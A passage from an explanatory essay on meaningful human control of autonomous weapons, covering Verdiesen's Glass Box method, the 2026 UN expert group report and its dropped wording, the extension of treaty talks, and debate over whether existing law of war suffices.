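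Verdiesen brings in values through the *Glass Box* method, which has two stages. In the interpretation stage, people translate values into norms and then into requirements, much as in a values hierarchy. In the observation stage, they check the machine's behaviour against those requirements. They only have to observe its inputs and behaviour, so this works even if nobody understands the machine's inner workings. A feedback loop connects the layers, so that what people learn from one mission can change the rules for the next.

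Before a flight by the weapon that circles for hours looking for radars, planners could turn the protection of civilians into a requirement to stay two kilometres from any school. Afterwards, reviewers could check the log, and if the weapon came within 500 metres of a school, a parliamentary committee could ask why. Verdiesen treats accountability as explaining one's actions to a forum that can demand an explanation, as the committee can. Engineers often have no clearly defined forum of this kind, and codes of conduct are a weak substitute.

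This framework answers more of the four questions than the directive does, because it covers values and who must explain what to whom. Its main weakness is that a review after the flight can prevent a second mistake but comes too late for the people in the school. The evidence for it is also preliminary, because she tried it on a toy example and in a simulation of mission planning and evaluation, not on a deployed weapon.

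### The September report

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that also covers mines and blinding lasers. It has 128 parties and works by consensus, so one country can block a proposal that most others support. Between 2024 and 2026, a group of government experts met for 30 days to agree on elements of a possible "instrument", a word chosen to leave open whether the result would be binding. They adopted their report on 4 September 2026.

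The report first describes the weapons it covers as those that can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention in those tasks. According to an unofficial United Nations transcript of the last day, the chair explained that the description depends on what a weapon can do, not what its makers designed it for. It covers a weapon if the people planning the attack name only a class of targets and the weapon works out which objects belong to it, but not if the planners have themselves picked out a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation.

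That line resembles the distinction between carrying out a decision people have made and making a new one. The experts' description would exclude a missile fired at a column of tanks that a commander has identified, and include Wood's anti-tank weapon, which looks for anything that resembles a tank. So the experts agreed on a fairly good description of the weapons for which human control is in doubt, but they agreed much less on what that control should consist of.

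At a preparatory meeting a week later, the chair said that the report requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, transcript). The draft that states discussed in March had called for "context appropriate human judgment and control" (The Straits Times, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*). Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged delegates to put "human" before both "judgment" and "control". Judging by how the chair and several delegations described the final text, "human" applies only to "judgment".

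Italy's delegate said that people may exercise this control directly or indirectly. Türkiye went further on the last day, stating for the record that the phrase sets no standard beyond existing law and does not require constant direct control during every phase of a weapon's use. Indirect control can still be meaningful, but only if something else makes it so, such as the commander's knowledge of what the weapon will do. According to Human Rights Watch, the text lost much of the wording that might have made indirect control meaningful. Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes.

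| What the final text dropped | Why it matters for meaningful human control |
|---|---|
| Ethical considerations | Moral reasons can go beyond what the law requires |
| Predictability and reliability | A commander cannot foresee the effects of a weapon whose behaviour she cannot predict |
| Explainability and traceability | Investigators need them to get from an attack to the people responsible |
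| Design and development | Some of the people who should answer for a weapon are its designers |

Human Rights Watch adds that the final text refers only to the law of war, while earlier drafts referred to international law as a whole. The earlier wording covered human rights law, for example, which protects people outside armed conflict.

The losses are not quite as complete as the table suggests. The chair told the preparatory meeting that the measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that people *can* understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect. This requirement preserves some of the idea of predictability. An earlier version had asked states to ensure that people *did* understand. The chair softened it because this is difficult to ensure, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the day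 before the adoption. The tracing condition is also ambiguous about whether people must actually understand or only be able to.

The same transcript shows how consensus can remove a rule that few people openly oppose. Some delegations would not accept the word "shall" in one paragraph because it sounded like a treaty. The chair worried that "should" would weaken states' existing duties, so he deleted the paragraph. Austria regretted the deletion because the paragraph had covered manufacturing, among other things.

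A week later, France's delegate praised the report but said it still lacked, among other things, legal reviews of modified weapons, technical requirements for testing, and limits on a weapon's ability to change the parameters of its own mission. The last omission is serious because, if a commander restricts a weapon to one valley for one hour, her control depends on the weapon being unable to extend that time.

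### Two more years

The convention's parties met in November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. By September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules, including 70 of the convention's parties, a majority. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted for a resolution on the subject at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee on 29 October. A group of seven countries wanted a draft protocol in 2027, and Peru's ambassador proposed 2028. The United States proposed taking five years to draft non-binding guidelines, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*.

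The compromise, reached early on 21 November, gives the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work on an instrument, after which it will recommend whether to make the instrument binding. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the group will "develop" the instrument instead, as reported in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

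In Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The parties still decide by consensus, so any state that opposed binding rules in 2026 can oppose them again in 2028. Campaigners have therefore identified the General Assembly as an alternative, since a majority there can vote to start negotiations.

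### Is existing law enough?

Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting that the law of war fully applies to weapons that use AI, and that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or bans. He accepted that human control is important for complying with the law, but said each state should decide what form it takes. He also claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm the law is meant to prevent. The United States also holds that existing law is enough. *Human Responsibility Retained*, an analysis from West Point's Lieber Institute, says that US delegations have consistently opposed fixed formulas such as "meaningful human control".

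There is a reasonable argument for this position. The law of war already forbids attacks that fail to distinguish civilians from soldiers or that would do excessive harm to civilians, and it requires commanders to take precautions. These rules apply to whoever uses a weapon, however advanced the weapon is. If a weapon cannot recognise a surrendering soldier, using it where soldiers are likely to surrender is already unlawful. A fixed formula could also prohibit too much, including missile defences such as Iron Dome. The US delegation wants more work on how the existing rules apply and on when states should review modified weapons, which would be useful with or without a treaty.

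Supporters of a treaty reply that the existing rules assume knowledge a commander may not have. For example, after she launches a weapon at a radar, the enemy might move the radar next to a school. A treaty could limit how long a weapon may search for targets and how large an area it may cover, so that the commander is still likely to know what is in that area. Existing law might be read as already requiring such limits as a precaution. But if each state sets its own limits, a state that wants a nine-hour search can decide that nine hours is acceptable. Austria's delegate similarly warned that many national interpretations could undermine the law.

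In a paper for the September session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, also proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. It would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the ICRC's law blog, renewed the call for a ban in December. Existing law does not protect a healthy, fighting soldier from a machine that identifies him correctly, because soldiers are lawful targets for most of a war. A new rule is therefore needed if, as Asaro thinks, a person must make the decision to kill him. Readers who reject that view will find this part of the case for a treaty weak, even if they accept the part about searching for nine hours.

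A treaty's effect would also be uncertain if the states with the most advanced weapons did not join. Countries frustrated with the UN talks on landmines negotiated a ban elsewhere. The United States never ratified it, but over time stopped deploying the mines and reduced its stockpile, which suggests that a treaty can influence states outside it. But several European countries have recently left the treaty because they feel threatened by Russia. Autonomous weapons may be harder to give up than landmines, since governments expect them to matter more in future wars.

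In Arab News' *‘A moral red line’*, Jean-Marc Rickli, a security researcher in Geneva, calls the scope of the treaty talks "very narrow" because it leaves out much of the military use of AI, particularly software that generates targets. A program like Lavender only recommends whom to attack, so it is not an autonomous weapon under the September description. An army could comply fully with even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons while its officers spent only a few seconds approving each of the program's recommendations.
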